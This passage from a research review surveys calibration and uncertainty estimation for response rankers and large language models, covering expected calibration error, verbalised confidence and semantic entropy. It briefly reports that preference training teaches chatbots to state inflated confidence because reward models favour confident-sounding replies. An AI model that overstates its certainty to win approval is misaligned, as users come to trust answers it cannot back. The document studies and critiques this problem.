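2. Draw a new $w$ for each example, given its current score.
3. Draw new scores from the bell curve that these values of $w$ define, with covariance $(K^{-1}+\text{diag}(w))^{-1}$, where $K$ holds the kernel similarities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and use the final values of $w$ to update the network.

Ye and colleagues ran ten rounds in each of 30 parallel chains. They also give a proof that confidence stays bounded far from the data. The proof adapts an argument about linear output layers and treats the average score as growing in proportion to distance. Their kernel supports a simpler and stronger conclusion, because all similarities go to zero far from every training vector. The score therefore returns to zero and the confidence to 50%, as in the small example above.

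The results across domains, as R10@1 and then ECE:

| Trained on → tested on | BERT | Ensemble of five | SNGP | PG-DRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDialog → MANtIS | 0.378 / 0.343 | 0.405 / 0.331 | 0.340 / 0.307 | 0.530 / 0.101 |
| MANtIS → MSDialog | 0.424 / 0.514 | 0.457 / 0.503 | 0.333 / 0.485 | 0.330 / 0.091 |

These calibration errors are far lower than GPF-BERT's (0.206 and 0.364). In the second transfer, however, PG-DRR was much less accurate than BERT, so an operator would get better-calibrated confidence but worse replies. The R10@1 of 0.530 in the first transfer is surprisingly close to the 0.556 of a BERT trained on MANtIS itself. With RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, PG-DRR cut ECE from 0.208 to 0.110 on familiar data and from 0.385 to 0.166 across domains, with almost the same accuracy as the plain network.

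PG-DRR took 17.1 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 11.5 for BERT, 57.4 for the ensemble and 111.3 for dropout. It was therefore 3.4 times as fast as the ensemble and 6.5 times as fast as dropout, although the paper gives a factor of at least eight.

A more serious problem is that all eight cross-domain ECE values for the baselines (BERT, dropout, the ensemble and SNGP) are identical in the two papers to three decimals, as are their reported variations between runs. Yet the accuracies mostly differ, the rankers trained for different lengths of time, and one "ensemble" has two members while the other has five. Ye and colleagues write that the baselines had to be trained from scratch, but separate measurements would not agree this closely, so at least one paper probably took its baseline ECEs from the other's experiments. If so, the size of the improvement in that paper is uncertain,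 because its new ranker and the baselines trained under different conditions.

### Why one study reports 0.009 and another 0.343

Penha and Hauff also trained a plain BERT ranker on MSDialog and tested it on MANtIS. They report an R10@1 of 0.398 and an ECE of 0.009, while the GPF-BERT paper reports 0.378 and 0.343. The second calibration error is 38 times the first, although the rankers were about equally accurate and both studies used ten bins and trained for one pass with the same learning rate.

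One difference is the set of predictions used to calculate the ECE. Penha and Hauff used single pairs, half of them relevant. The GPF-BERT paper doesn't specify what it used, but it can't have been balanced pairs. On balanced pairs, a ranker that gave every pair a probability of 1 would have an ECE of 0.5. To reach 0.616, a ranker would have to give high scores mostly to wrong replies, and it then could not find the true reply three times as often as chance. The calculation must have used either the chosen reply from each list or all ten candidates.

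This difference alone could explain the gap. Suppose Penha and Hauff's ranker gave its chosen reply an average probability of 0.74 on MANtIS, which is quite possible for the highest of ten scores, even if the probabilities are accurate on balanced pairs. The ranker was right 39.8% of the time, so its ECE over chosen replies would be at least 0.34, while the same outputs give an ECE of 0.009 by the other method.

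The training negatives differ too. Penha and Hauff trained with one wrong reply, chosen by keyword search, for each true one. GPF-BERT was trained with nine, chosen at random. This gave its ranker the right proportion of true replies for lists of ten, which should have lowered its confidence. But a ranker can reject most random negatives by detecting a change of subject, so it may give a high relevance score to a wrong reply on the right subject.

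The pattern of errors fits this explanation. The GPF-BERT experiments used an older Ubuntu collection whose standard test lists contain random wrong replies, like those in training. Plain BERT's ECE was lowest on this collection, both for the ranker trained on it (0.037) and for the two trained on other collections (0.109 and 0.071). On MANtIS and MSDialog, it was high even without a change of domain. Ye and colleagues say that the wrong candidates for MANtIS were found by keyword search, but elsewhere in the paper they say that the test candidates were random. Part of the apparent effect of a new domain in the table may therefore come from harder wrong replies.

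Two ECEs are comparable only if they describe the same kind of prediction, with the same share of wrong candidates from the same kind of source. The two studies therefore can't be ranked yet, and GPF-BERT's ECE of 0.025 on MSDialog doesn't mean that it is worse calibrated than Penha and Hauff's plain BERT, which had 0.006. One could measure how much each difference matters by calculating both kinds of ECE for the same saved predictions and then retraining with the other kind of negatives.

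### Distance-aware layers on large language models

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, added an SNGP layer to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their model reads a user's prompt with two possible replies and predicts which one people would prefer, a task close to response ranking. Developers use such preference models, also called reward models, to train chatbots, but the models often fail on replies unlike those in their training data. On the hard part of the RM-Bench test, a leading reward model of this size was right 46.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. DeepSeek-R1, a large model that reasons before answering, was right 78.9% of the time but is far slower.

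Xu and colleagues therefore wanted to send only the doubtful pairs to the large model. Their preference score is

$$p = \frac{g(h)}{u}, \qquad u=\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi(h)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(h)},$$

where $g(h)$ is the raw score and $u$ the uncertainty due to distance. The formula is nearly the same as in GPF-BERT, but the number $\lambda$ lets the experimenters decide how strongly distance should count. They also made an extra pass through all the training data to compute $\Sigma$, which avoids the running average. They sent a pair to the judge when $u$ was high, and ignored whether $g(h)$ was close to zero. Their reasoning was that a judge can help with an unfamiliar pair but not with two replies that people like equally.

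Average uncertainty was higher on two outside benchmarks than on the training and validation data, and accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. Sending the most uncertain pairs to the judge improved accuracy more than sending the same number of random pairs, and it also led to better chatbots after training. This is direct evidence, missing from the 2023 dialogue papers, that the distance signal can work on a modern language model. However, random selection is a weak baseline, and although the results show that $u$ helps find errors, they don't show that the model's probabilities are calibrated.

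Later papers apply related ideas to other parts of the network. *Revisiting Kernel Attention with Correlated Gaussian Process Representation* (2025) builds Gaussian processes into the attention layers and reports better calibration than earlier methods when judging whether unfamiliar sentences are grammatical. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) uses random Fourier features to reduce the computation such attention requires. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) derives a fine-tuning method from Gaussian processes and applies it to models with up to 30 billion parameters, at about 1.2 times the usual training time. It treats the added weights as uncertain rather than measuring distance at the output.

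Distance can also be measured without a Gaussian process or any retraining. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes using Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a hidden vector lies from the average training vector, relative to the usual spread in that direction. This still requires access to the model's hidden vectors, and SNGP also requires control over its training. A company that rents a closed chatbot normally has neither and can only work with what the chatbot returns.

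## Chatbots that state their own confidence: from BlenderBot to language models

A chatbot can also express confidence in the reply itself, either as a number or through wording such as "I'm not sure, but". Users can read this verbalised confidence without access to the model. A chatbot is linguistically calibrated if the certainty of its wording matches how often its answers are right. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues tested this on BlenderBot, an open-domain chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (2022). Its developers had pretrained BlenderBot on Reddit discussions and tuned it for engaging small talk. When someone asked it whether a kilogram of feathers or of stone is heavier, it confidently answered that the feathers are.

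### A small-talk model answers quiz questions

Mielke and colleagues asked BlenderBot questions by quiz enthusiasts from the TriviaQA collection, without giving it documents to look up the answers. Three annotators judged the confidence and correctness of each test reply. The confidence categories were admitting not knowing, answering with doubt and answering confidently. The correctness categories were an absurd or missing answer, an ordinary wrong answer, a right answer with false additions and a right answer. The 12 combinations of these categories, plus a class for replies that ignored the question, make 13 classes.

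The analysis reduces correctness to right or wrong and counts a right answer with false additions as right, so BlenderBot got credit for calling Vishnu and Shiva gods of Hinduism, Buddhism and Jainism.

The annotators found confidence much harder to judge than correctness. On a validation sample, all three agreed on whether a reply was correct in 94% of cases, but on its level of confidence in only 44%. One reason is that BlenderBot's settings required replies of at least 20 tokens (words or parts of words). It couldn't stop after "I don't know", and a reply that continues "but I do know that..." fits both of the lower confidence levels.

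### Predicting correctness and changing the wording

The first of the repair's two parts is a calibrator, a small network that takes BlenderBot's internal vectors for the question and the reply and outputs the probability that the reply is right. Mielke and colleagues trained it on 50,000 TriviaQA questions. A program marked a reply as right if it contained an accepted answer.

The calibrator's ECE was 0.018, but always predicting BlenderBot's accuracy of 4.8% would do even better. The average negative log-likelihood is more informative. The calibrator scored 0.165, compared with about 0.193 for that constant prediction, so it had learned something, but not much. A version that saw only the question had a lower ECE (0.006) but a worse negative log-likelihood (0.180).

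A separate BERT model that read only text reached 0.164, so the internal vectors were not essential. Some types of question, such as those beginning with "who" or "which", were especially hard for BlenderBot, and a model can learn this from the words alone.

The second part changes the wording. Mielke and colleagues fine-tuned BlenderBot to follow a marker for the desired level of confidence. At first this often changed the answer as well as the tone, and only 57% of right answers stayed right when the marker was set to confident. They then trained a version that also received the original reply and a marker to keep its content, which raised the figure to 88%.

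The finished system words a reply confidently if the calibrator's probability is above 0.375, and doubtfully otherwise. When asked what kind of animal a frogmouth is, the original BlenderBot confidently described it as a freshwater reptile. The new system replied, "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of freshwater fish." Both answers are wrong, because a frogmouth is a bird, but the second at least expresses doubt.

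These are the results on 3,793 test questions. The two approximate figures follow from the others:

| | Original BlenderBot | With calibrator and controlled wording |
|---|---|---|
| Confident replies | 1,062 | 72 |
| Share of these that were right | 13.7% | 38.9% |
| All other replies | 2,731 | 3,721 |
| Share of these that were right | about 1.3% | about 4.4% |
| Right overall | 4.8% | 5.1% |

Confident replies became almost three times as reliable but very rare. The original BlenderBot gave about four fifths of its right answers confidently, and the new system only about one in seven. When the wording is treated as a two-level confidence score, AUROC falls from about 0.77 to 0.57. The original wording was far too confident, yet it separated right answers from wrong ones better. A lower threshold might have kept more of that separation, but Mielke and colleagues chose 0.375 because it gave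 the highest share of right answers among confident replies.

Some of the gain also came without the calibrator. With the marker set to doubt for every question, 0.7% of replies still sounded confident, and 22.2% of those were right.

Only BlenderBot was tested under distribution shift, since it had learned small talk and had to answer quiz questions. For the calibrator and the controlled wording, the training and test questions both came from TriviaQA, and even the threshold was chosen using the first 1,000 test questions. The study therefore shows that one can learn to predict a chatbot's errors on a task unfamiliar to the chatbot, given 50,000 marked examples of that task. It did not test the calibrator on another set of questions, where patterns like the one with "who" and "which" might not hold.

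### Asking a language model for a number

Large language models can follow instructions, so an experimenter can simply ask for a probability. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues compared several ways of asking. The model gives one guess with a probability, or several guesses with a probability for each, or chooses a phrase such as "likely". They converted the phrases into numbers with the help of a survey of 123 people. For comparison, they also measured confidence by the agreement among ten answers, as van Buuren did. These are the ECEs for GPT-4:

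| | TriviaQA | SciQ (science exam questions) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| One guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Phrases | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement in nearly every case, and listing alternatives helped on the harder datasets. But the dataset mattered more than the way of asking. With one guess, GPT-4's calibration error was almost 15 times as high on TruthfulQA as on TriviaQA, so a test on TriviaQA's quiz questions alone would have made it look reliable.

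Researchers still use these formats. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) reports that a single confidence score tends to be too high, that asking for several guesses reduces the problem, and that asking for a probability distribution over possible answers works best.

### The effect of preference training

Developers usually train a pretrained chatbot with a reward model to produce replies that people prefer. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found one way this can cause overconfidence. When they attached a high or a low confidence score to the same reply, reward models consistently rated the version with the high score above the one with the low score, even for replies that people had rejected. Chatbots trained on preferences also gave mostly high confidence scores on commonsense questions, while the models from before that training used more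 of the scale.

Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections. One retrains the reward model to prefer high scores on good replies and low scores on bad ones. With a small Llama model, this lowered ECE on school mathematics by 6.4 points compared with ordinary preference training and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. The other changes the reward during training:

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5),$$

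where $\hat r$ is the reward for the reply without its confidence score, $\bar r$ is a running average of past rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1. A reply worth 1.5 earns 1.9 with a confidence of 0.9 and only 1.2 with 0.2. A reply worth 0.5 earns 0.1 with the high confidence and 0.8 with the low one. Neither correction needs the right answers, which makes them cheap, but it also means that confidence learns to follow what people are likely to prefer. They may prefer a persuasive mistake.

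Preference training is only one part of post-training. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open pretrained models with their chat versions on a standard multiple-choice exam. Average ECE, calculated from the probabilities of the answer letters, was 0.062 for the pretrained models and 0.193 for the chat versions. Putting the prompt in the usual chat format raised the chat versions' ECE to 0.220. Accuracy improved at both steps.

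They then asked the models how likely each answer was to be right, presenting it either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. The stated percentage was on average 18 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. Moving the answer to the user's message also reduced ECE. This reduction is less impressive than it looks because they asked about all four options of every question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong and lowering confidence across the board would reduce ECE.

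*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a developer who wants a high score has reason to train a model to guess.

The effect of training models to reason is less clear. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that calibration on factual questions got worse when models learned from examples of reasoning and partly recovered with reinforcement learning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers worsened both ECE and the Brier score outside the training domain. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the first is a recovery from an intermediate stage of training and the second is a comparison with the starting model.

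### When the subject or difficulty changes

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, following a preregistered plan. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, where they were right 59% of the time, and mostly underconfident on easy science and reading questions. Only 86 of the 230 logic questions remained after data cleaning, so the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy on them is uncertain.

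Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also had the models guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. Official life tables supply the true probability. For a margin of one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 points between the two margins, while the true probability rose by 82. The BERT ranker's confidence also changed too little when Lee and colleagues replaced words.

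The five reasoning models did much better on this task than the other six, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150. Some of them may have seen the life tables in training.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a small benchmark that tested 15 models, including four released in early 2026. Its 200 private multiple-choice questions cover mathematics, spatial puzzles, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, so a recent model can still be very badly calibrated.

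Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and book quotations but slightly underconfident on the unknowable facts. Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories.

A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the best models can match a person. This conclusion seems wrong once accuracy is considered, because the volunteer's confidence added much more information about individual answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro's did. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored 0.143 by stating that figure for every answer. The same method would have given the volunteer, who was right 70.5% of the time, a score of 0.208.

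The unknowable questions are also flawed. The better models stated 25% confidence, as they should, but guessed right considerably more often, so the wrong options probably contained clues to the answer. With only 50 questions per category, small differences between models mean little.

Some researchers train models to state better-calibrated probabilities and then test them on other subjects. *CALIBER* (2026) trained confidence on mathematics and reports better calibration on graduate-level science and quiz questions. It treats a set of difficult factual questions as a more extreme shift and discusses it separately. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*, supervised training on confidence scores reduced calibration error outside the training domain, but the scores still separated right answers from wrong ones poorly there (AUROC 0.61). Further reinforcement learning that took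 confidence into account raised the AUROC above 0.71 for four of five methods.

All these tests use single questions. They don't show how stated confidence changes over several turns or after a user objects.

### Self-assessment or imitation

The practical case for stated confidence is strong because it takes only one short request and is the only measure available for many commercial models. It can also be as good as the alternatives. Michael and colleagues compared it with token probabilities in three models and found it slightly better calibrated, although the reasoning the models wrote before answering made the token probabilities a poor comparison. Among reasoning models, stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true probability in the lifespan task, which copying a confident tone could not produce.

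The case against stated confidence is that a stated probability is just more generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that models have learned how people express confidence but not how often people are right when they express it. Consistent with this view, 91% of the numbers given by the non-reasoning models in Michael and colleagues' study were multiples of five, and people also tend to round this way.

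Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for evidence of imitation in the training data. For each answer, they retrieved ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for confidence. They estimated each text's influence by how similarly training on that text and training on the model's output would change the model's weights. For OLMo2-13B, an open model, the texts matched to the question and answer had more influence than those matched to the confidence request in only about 44% of comparisons. For two smaller OLMo models, the figures were 59% and 54%.

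This is weak evidence of imitation. The larger model differs from the smaller ones in the direction the theory predicts, but leaving the stated confidence out of the calculation hardly changed the results. Xia and colleagues take that as a sign of robustness, but it could equally mean that the method mainly measures influence on the rest of the exchange rather than on the stated confidence.

A more direct test by Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, suggests that stated confidence partly measures something other than correctness. Models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later decided whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". In four non-reasoning models, including the recent Gemma 4, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80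 for token probabilities. On one exam, Gemma 4 stated a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers.

Stated confidence predicted the model's later decision much better than it predicted correctness. The median AUROC was 0.20 higher for the decision than for correctness when the model stated its confidence as a number and 0.13 higher when it used a verbal label, but only 0.02 higher for token probabilities. Kumaran points out that such a gap could arise even if confidence reflected only correctness, for example if the model withheld every answer below a cut-off. He therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision but was hardly better than chance at predicting correctness. Four reasoning models showed a similar gap between decision and correctness.

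Imitation of tone doesn't fully explain stated confidence either. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines whether a model works out its confidence only on request or already while answering. According to a summary of this line of research in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the model computes its confidence while answering and retrieves the result later. The stored result also explains differences in stated confidence that token probabilities do not.

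The difficulty may lie in getting a model's internal estimate of its accuracy into its reply. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy inside several models, but in a direction almost orthogonal to the one that controls stated confidence. Its remedy, which resembles Mielke and colleagues' pipeline, reads the internal estimate and then adjusts the model's activations until the stated confidence matches. This reduced calibration error in every model tested.

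## Generated replies when many answers are acceptable

Calibration compares confidence with how often replies are right, so it requires a way to mark each reply right or wrong. Response ranking provides one, because only the logged message counts as correct. But a chatbot that writes its own answer to "How was your weekend?" could give thousands of good replies. If it spread its probability evenly over a thousand of them, each would have a probability of 0.001. That would be far too low as a measure of confidence that a reply is acceptable, although the model would have made no mistake.

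When many replies are acceptable, some researchers compare a model's confidence with the chance that its reply is acceptable. Others compare the variation in the model's replies with the variation in people's replies in the same conversation.

### Where the variation comes from

Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, trace the variation in human replies to three steps: interpreting the message, deciding what to convey and choosing the words. People may interpret "I have a date" differently because "date" can mean a fruit or an appointment. People who interpret a message the same way may still want to convey different things, especially in dialogue and storytelling. In translation, the source text largely determines what to convey. Two people who want to convey the same thing can also word it differently.

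A model's design, its fitted parameters and distribution shift all add uncertainty. How a chatbot should respond depends on the source of the uncertainty. It should ask for clarification if a message is ambiguous and may need to decline if the subject is unfamiliar, but it can pick any good reply if the message allows many.

Baan and colleagues also criticise the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, because it assumes that data uncertainty is irreducible and model uncertainty is reducible. If annotators' replies vary because their instructions were vague, clearer instructions reduce this data uncertainty. Context can do the same in a conversation. If an operator describes a chatbot character's weekend in detail, the chatbot has far fewer suitable answers to questions about that weekend than it would with no description. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) also calls the two-way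 division too crude for language models and gives dialogue as a case where many replies are equally valid.

### How much people's replies vary, and how much DialoGPT's do

In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) measured this variation in open-domain dialogue, storytelling, translation and text simplification. For dialogue, they used 1,028 short conversations from DailyDialog++, which adds five human-written replies to each DailyDialog conversation. For each conversation, two or three annotators wrote one to three of these replies each. The researchers then drew ten replies per conversation from DialoGPT, a 2020 chatbot.

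They measured the distance between two replies in three ways, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Words:** the share of words, or short word sequences, that have no match in the other reply. "Sure, go ahead" and "Sure, go on" contain six words in total, two of them unmatched, so the distance is 0.33.
- **Grammar:** the same calculation on parts of speech, such as noun or verb, instead of the words themselves.
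- **Meaning:** the cosine distance between numerical representations of the two replies, computed with a version of Sentence-BERT.

For each conversation, the study compared the distances between pairs of human replies with those between pairs of model replies. Human-written text varied more in dialogue than in any other task, by all three measures, and many pairs of replies had no words in common. DialoGPT's replies varied even more. The storytelling model also varied too much, while the translation and simplification models varied too little.

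The size of the mismatch is the average amount by which one set of distances would have to shift to match the other, known as the Wasserstein distance. These are the averages when the models sampled directly from their own probabilities:

| | Words | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, DialoGPT and people | 0.095 | 0.106 | 0.113 |
| Stories, GPT-2 and people | 0.075 | 0.108 | 0.096 |
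| Translation, Opus-MT and people | 0.250 | 0.155 | 0.130 |
| Stories, two groups of people | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.051 |

The last row shows how far two groups of people differ from each other. Dialogue has no such row because five replies are too few to split into groups. Common ways of restricting which words DialoGPT may sample hardly changed the mismatch in meaning, which stayed between 0.110 and 0.113.

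In one conversation, the last speaker says they need to take a business call. All five human replies were short and told the speaker to go ahead. DialoGPT mostly wrote long statements, including "You don't need a business call. You need a friend." The spread of the model's replies was a sign of error here, because the situation called for only one kind of reply. Measuring that spread without comparing the replies with human ones would not reveal the error.

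Matching human variation doesn't guarantee good replies, though. In a conversation that included a marriage proposal, the distances between DialoGPT's replies matched those between human replies well, yet several of its replies were incoherent or hostile.

Some of the mismatch may come from how the human replies were collected. Giulianelli and colleagues note that a person asked for several replies may deliberately make them different. The annotators also had instructions to avoid short, generic replies such as "Sure", which are common in real conversation.

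Distribution shift may also have contributed to the extra variation. Giulianelli and colleagues fine-tuned the storytelling and simplification models on their tasks but used DialoGPT with only its pretraining on Reddit discussions. Fine-tuning it on DailyDialog and repeating the test would show how much of the extra variation came from unfamiliar conversations. The result also may not hold for current chatbots, because DialoGPT did not have preference training, which changes how a model distributes its probability.

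### Computing uncertainty from generated text

An operator rarely has five human replies to each message and usually has to compute a score from the model's output alone. **Sequence likelihood** is the simplest. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns each a probability, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens before it. The probability of a reply $y$ with $T$ tokens is the product of these, and length normalisation takes their geometric mean:

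$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}), \qquad p_{\text{norm}}(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)^{1/T}.$$

If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token reply has a likelihood of 0.73 and a twenty-token reply has 0.12. Normalising by length gives both 0.9, which removes the penalty for length. However, the average can hide serious doubt about a single token. If the token that states a medicine's dose has a probability of 0.05 and the other nineteen have 0.99, the reply still scores 0.85. Probability is also split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", which lowers the likelihood of each.

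**Self-consistency**, which Tian and colleagues and van Buuren used, measures the agreement among repeated answers. It avoids both problems by comparing complete answers, and works well when these are short enough to match easily, such as names, numbers or options in a list.

**Semantic entropy** extends the idea to free text:

1. Sample several replies to the same prompt.
2. Use a language inference model to judge which replies entail each other, and put two replies in the same group if each entails the other.
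3. Take the share of replies in each group, $p(c)$, and compute the entropy over the groups:

$$\text{SE}=-\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c).$$

"I went out on Saturday" follows from "I went to the coast on Saturday", but not the other way round, so the method puts them in separate groups. The original version, by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, weights the groups by the model's probabilities for the replies instead of counting samples. They found that entropy over meanings predicted errors in short answers better than entropy over exact wordings. A 2024 *Nature* article by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues made the method widely known as a way to detect made-up answers to factual questions.

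Sampling a model several times can reveal uncertainty that its token probabilities don't show. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a very small Qwen model chose option D on a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of zero, although the answer was B. Five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, an entropy of 1.92 bits. This was above the cut-off, so the program sent the question to a larger model, which answered correctly. But a model that is practically certain of D would almost never sample another letter under the same settings, so the five samples must have used different settings from the first answer, and these may have created much of the variation.

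### The same entropy for ignorance and small talk

Three invented sets of samples show what semantic entropy can and can't distinguish:

| Message | Five sampled replies | Groups | Semantic entropy | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Myanmar? | Naypyidaw / Yangon / Mandalay / Bago / Sittwe | 5 | 1.61 | 1 of 5 |
| How was your weekend? | Lovely, we walked along the coast / Quiet, I mostly read / Far too short! / I finally painted the kitchen / I was ill, sadly | 5 | 1.61 | 5 of 5 |
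| What is the capital of Myanmar? | Yangon / It's Yangon / Rangoon / The capital is Yangon / Yangon | 1 | 0 | 0 of 5 |

The first two rows have the highest entropy possible with five samples. The model is guessing in the first row, but in the second it has produced five good replies. An operator who withheld all high-entropy replies would block the small talk in the second row and let through the third row, in which the model consistently names the former capital (Rangoon is the older name of Yangon).

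Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, put the difference between the first two rows into a formula. Let $p$ be the model's distribution over answers with different meanings, and $p^*$ the true distribution of correct answers. Then

$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\ln p(y)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\text{KL}(p^*\Vert p)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

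The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one and is zero when the two are identical. Suppose the model gives each of its five answers a probability of one fifth. Only one of the five capitals is correct, so the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$. If people would give the five weekend replies equally often, the aleatoric part is 1.61 and the epistemic part is zero, which gives the same total.

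The model's distribution $p$ is also the same in both cases, so no score computed from $p$ alone can distinguish them. Tomov and colleagues prove this in general and show that ensembles have the same problem. For example, if five models each assign all their probability to a different weekend reply, their disagreement is as large as it can be. The usual formula counts that disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, even though the models' average matches the human replies exactly.

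Two sets of questions with several correct answers were built to test existing methods. The answer distribution $p^*$ was estimated from how often texts mention each answer together with the question. For a question asking for an essential component of the fire triangle, the estimate is 35% for heat, 36% for fuel and 29% for oxygen. Existing methods predicted the epistemic part of the uncertainty little better than chance.

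The result depends on a demanding standard. By the formula, a model that says "oxygen" 98% of the time and gives the other two components 1% each has an epistemic uncertainty of 2.18. This is higher than for the model guessing the capital of Myanmar, even though all its answers are correct. A user who needs one component has no reason to care how often the model names the others. The standard makes more sense when variety matters, for example when a chatbot suggests careers or holiday destinations to many people.

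In *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) use acceptability as the standard. Their score, ProbAR, is the share of sampled replies that a separate model judges adequate. A perfect judge would give the three rows in the table scores of 0.2, 1 and 0, which would rank them as an operator would want.

The tests of ProbAR used OPT models of 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, with ten samples per prompt. The prompts were follow-up questions about a passage, ambiguous factual questions, and unfinished texts whose next word the model had to predict. ProbAR separated good from bad answers better than semantic entropy in nearly every comparison, including on unambiguous questions, where it could catch confident errors. On 50 questions, ProbAR with an automatic judge also did better than semantic entropy with answers grouped by hand, so faulty grouping was not the main reason for the difference.

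Part of the advantage probably comes from the judge, Mistral-Nemo, which is newer than OPT. It can recognise errors that OPT can't, so the score reflects Mistral-Nemo's knowledge as well as OPT's uncertainty. If both models are wrong about an unfamiliar subject, the judge may accept OPT's errors. The tests also covered only short answers and no small talk. Ilia and Aziz note that each new task needs its own judge, which someone has to evaluate.

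### When all the samples agree on a wrong answer

A broader objection applies to the third row of the table. In *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue that the main uncertainty methods for language models measure agreement among outputs, not correctness. Semantic entropy sorts answers into groups without checking whether any are true. If a model always gives the same false answer, the score shows only that the answer is stable.

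They extend the argument to P(True), which asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of "True" as confidence. The extension is less convincing because P(True) doesn't compare several answers. Their evidence that it groups the model's beliefs is a plot in which answers with high and low P(True) lie in different parts of the model's internal space, but a good measure of correctness could produce a similar plot.

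Their comparison of methods is more worrying. On science questions answered by a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, they listed the 10% of questions that each method scored as most uncertain. About 15% of the questions on the semantic entropy list were also on the P(True) list (a Jaccard index of 0.080), compared with 10% expected for lists chosen at random. If both methods measured how likely the model was to be wrong, their lists should overlap much more.

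The best reply to the objection is that agreement is good evidence of correctness under conditions that Tomov and colleagues state precisely. Suppose each question has one right answer, and call the model confident if it gives its top answer at least 95% probability. If that answer is wrong, the right one has at most 5% probability, so the loss on that question is at least $-\ln 0.05 = 3.0$. If the average loss over all questions is 0.1, confident errors can therefore make up at most 0.1/3.0, or about 3.3%, of all questions. If the model is confident on 80% of questions, at least about 96% of its confident answers must be right.

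This explains why consistency has worked well on ordinary quiz questions and how distribution shift can undermine it. If the average loss rises to 1.0 on unfamiliar questions while the model stays confident on 80% of them, the same calculation guarantees only 58%. The true share may be higher, but the operator can't measure the new loss without labelled answers.

Chen and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that consistency often separates right answers from wrong ones on average, but say that easy examples dominate such results while the most dangerous errors are stable and confident. They propose allowing false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of correct answers and measuring how many errors a method still catches. A system that advises on medicines needs this stricter test, but a warning that catches half of a quiz chatbot's mistakes is still useful.

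An unfamiliar input can raise or lower the scores. If the model spreads its probability over several answers, samples vary and semantic entropy rises, as it should. If the input resembles something familiar, the model may give the familiar answer every time, as gpt-4o-mini did when it took AFC to mean the Asian Football Confederation. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) reports a related case, in which a three-billion-parameter model had low entropy when it misclassified the word "bug" in a software context.

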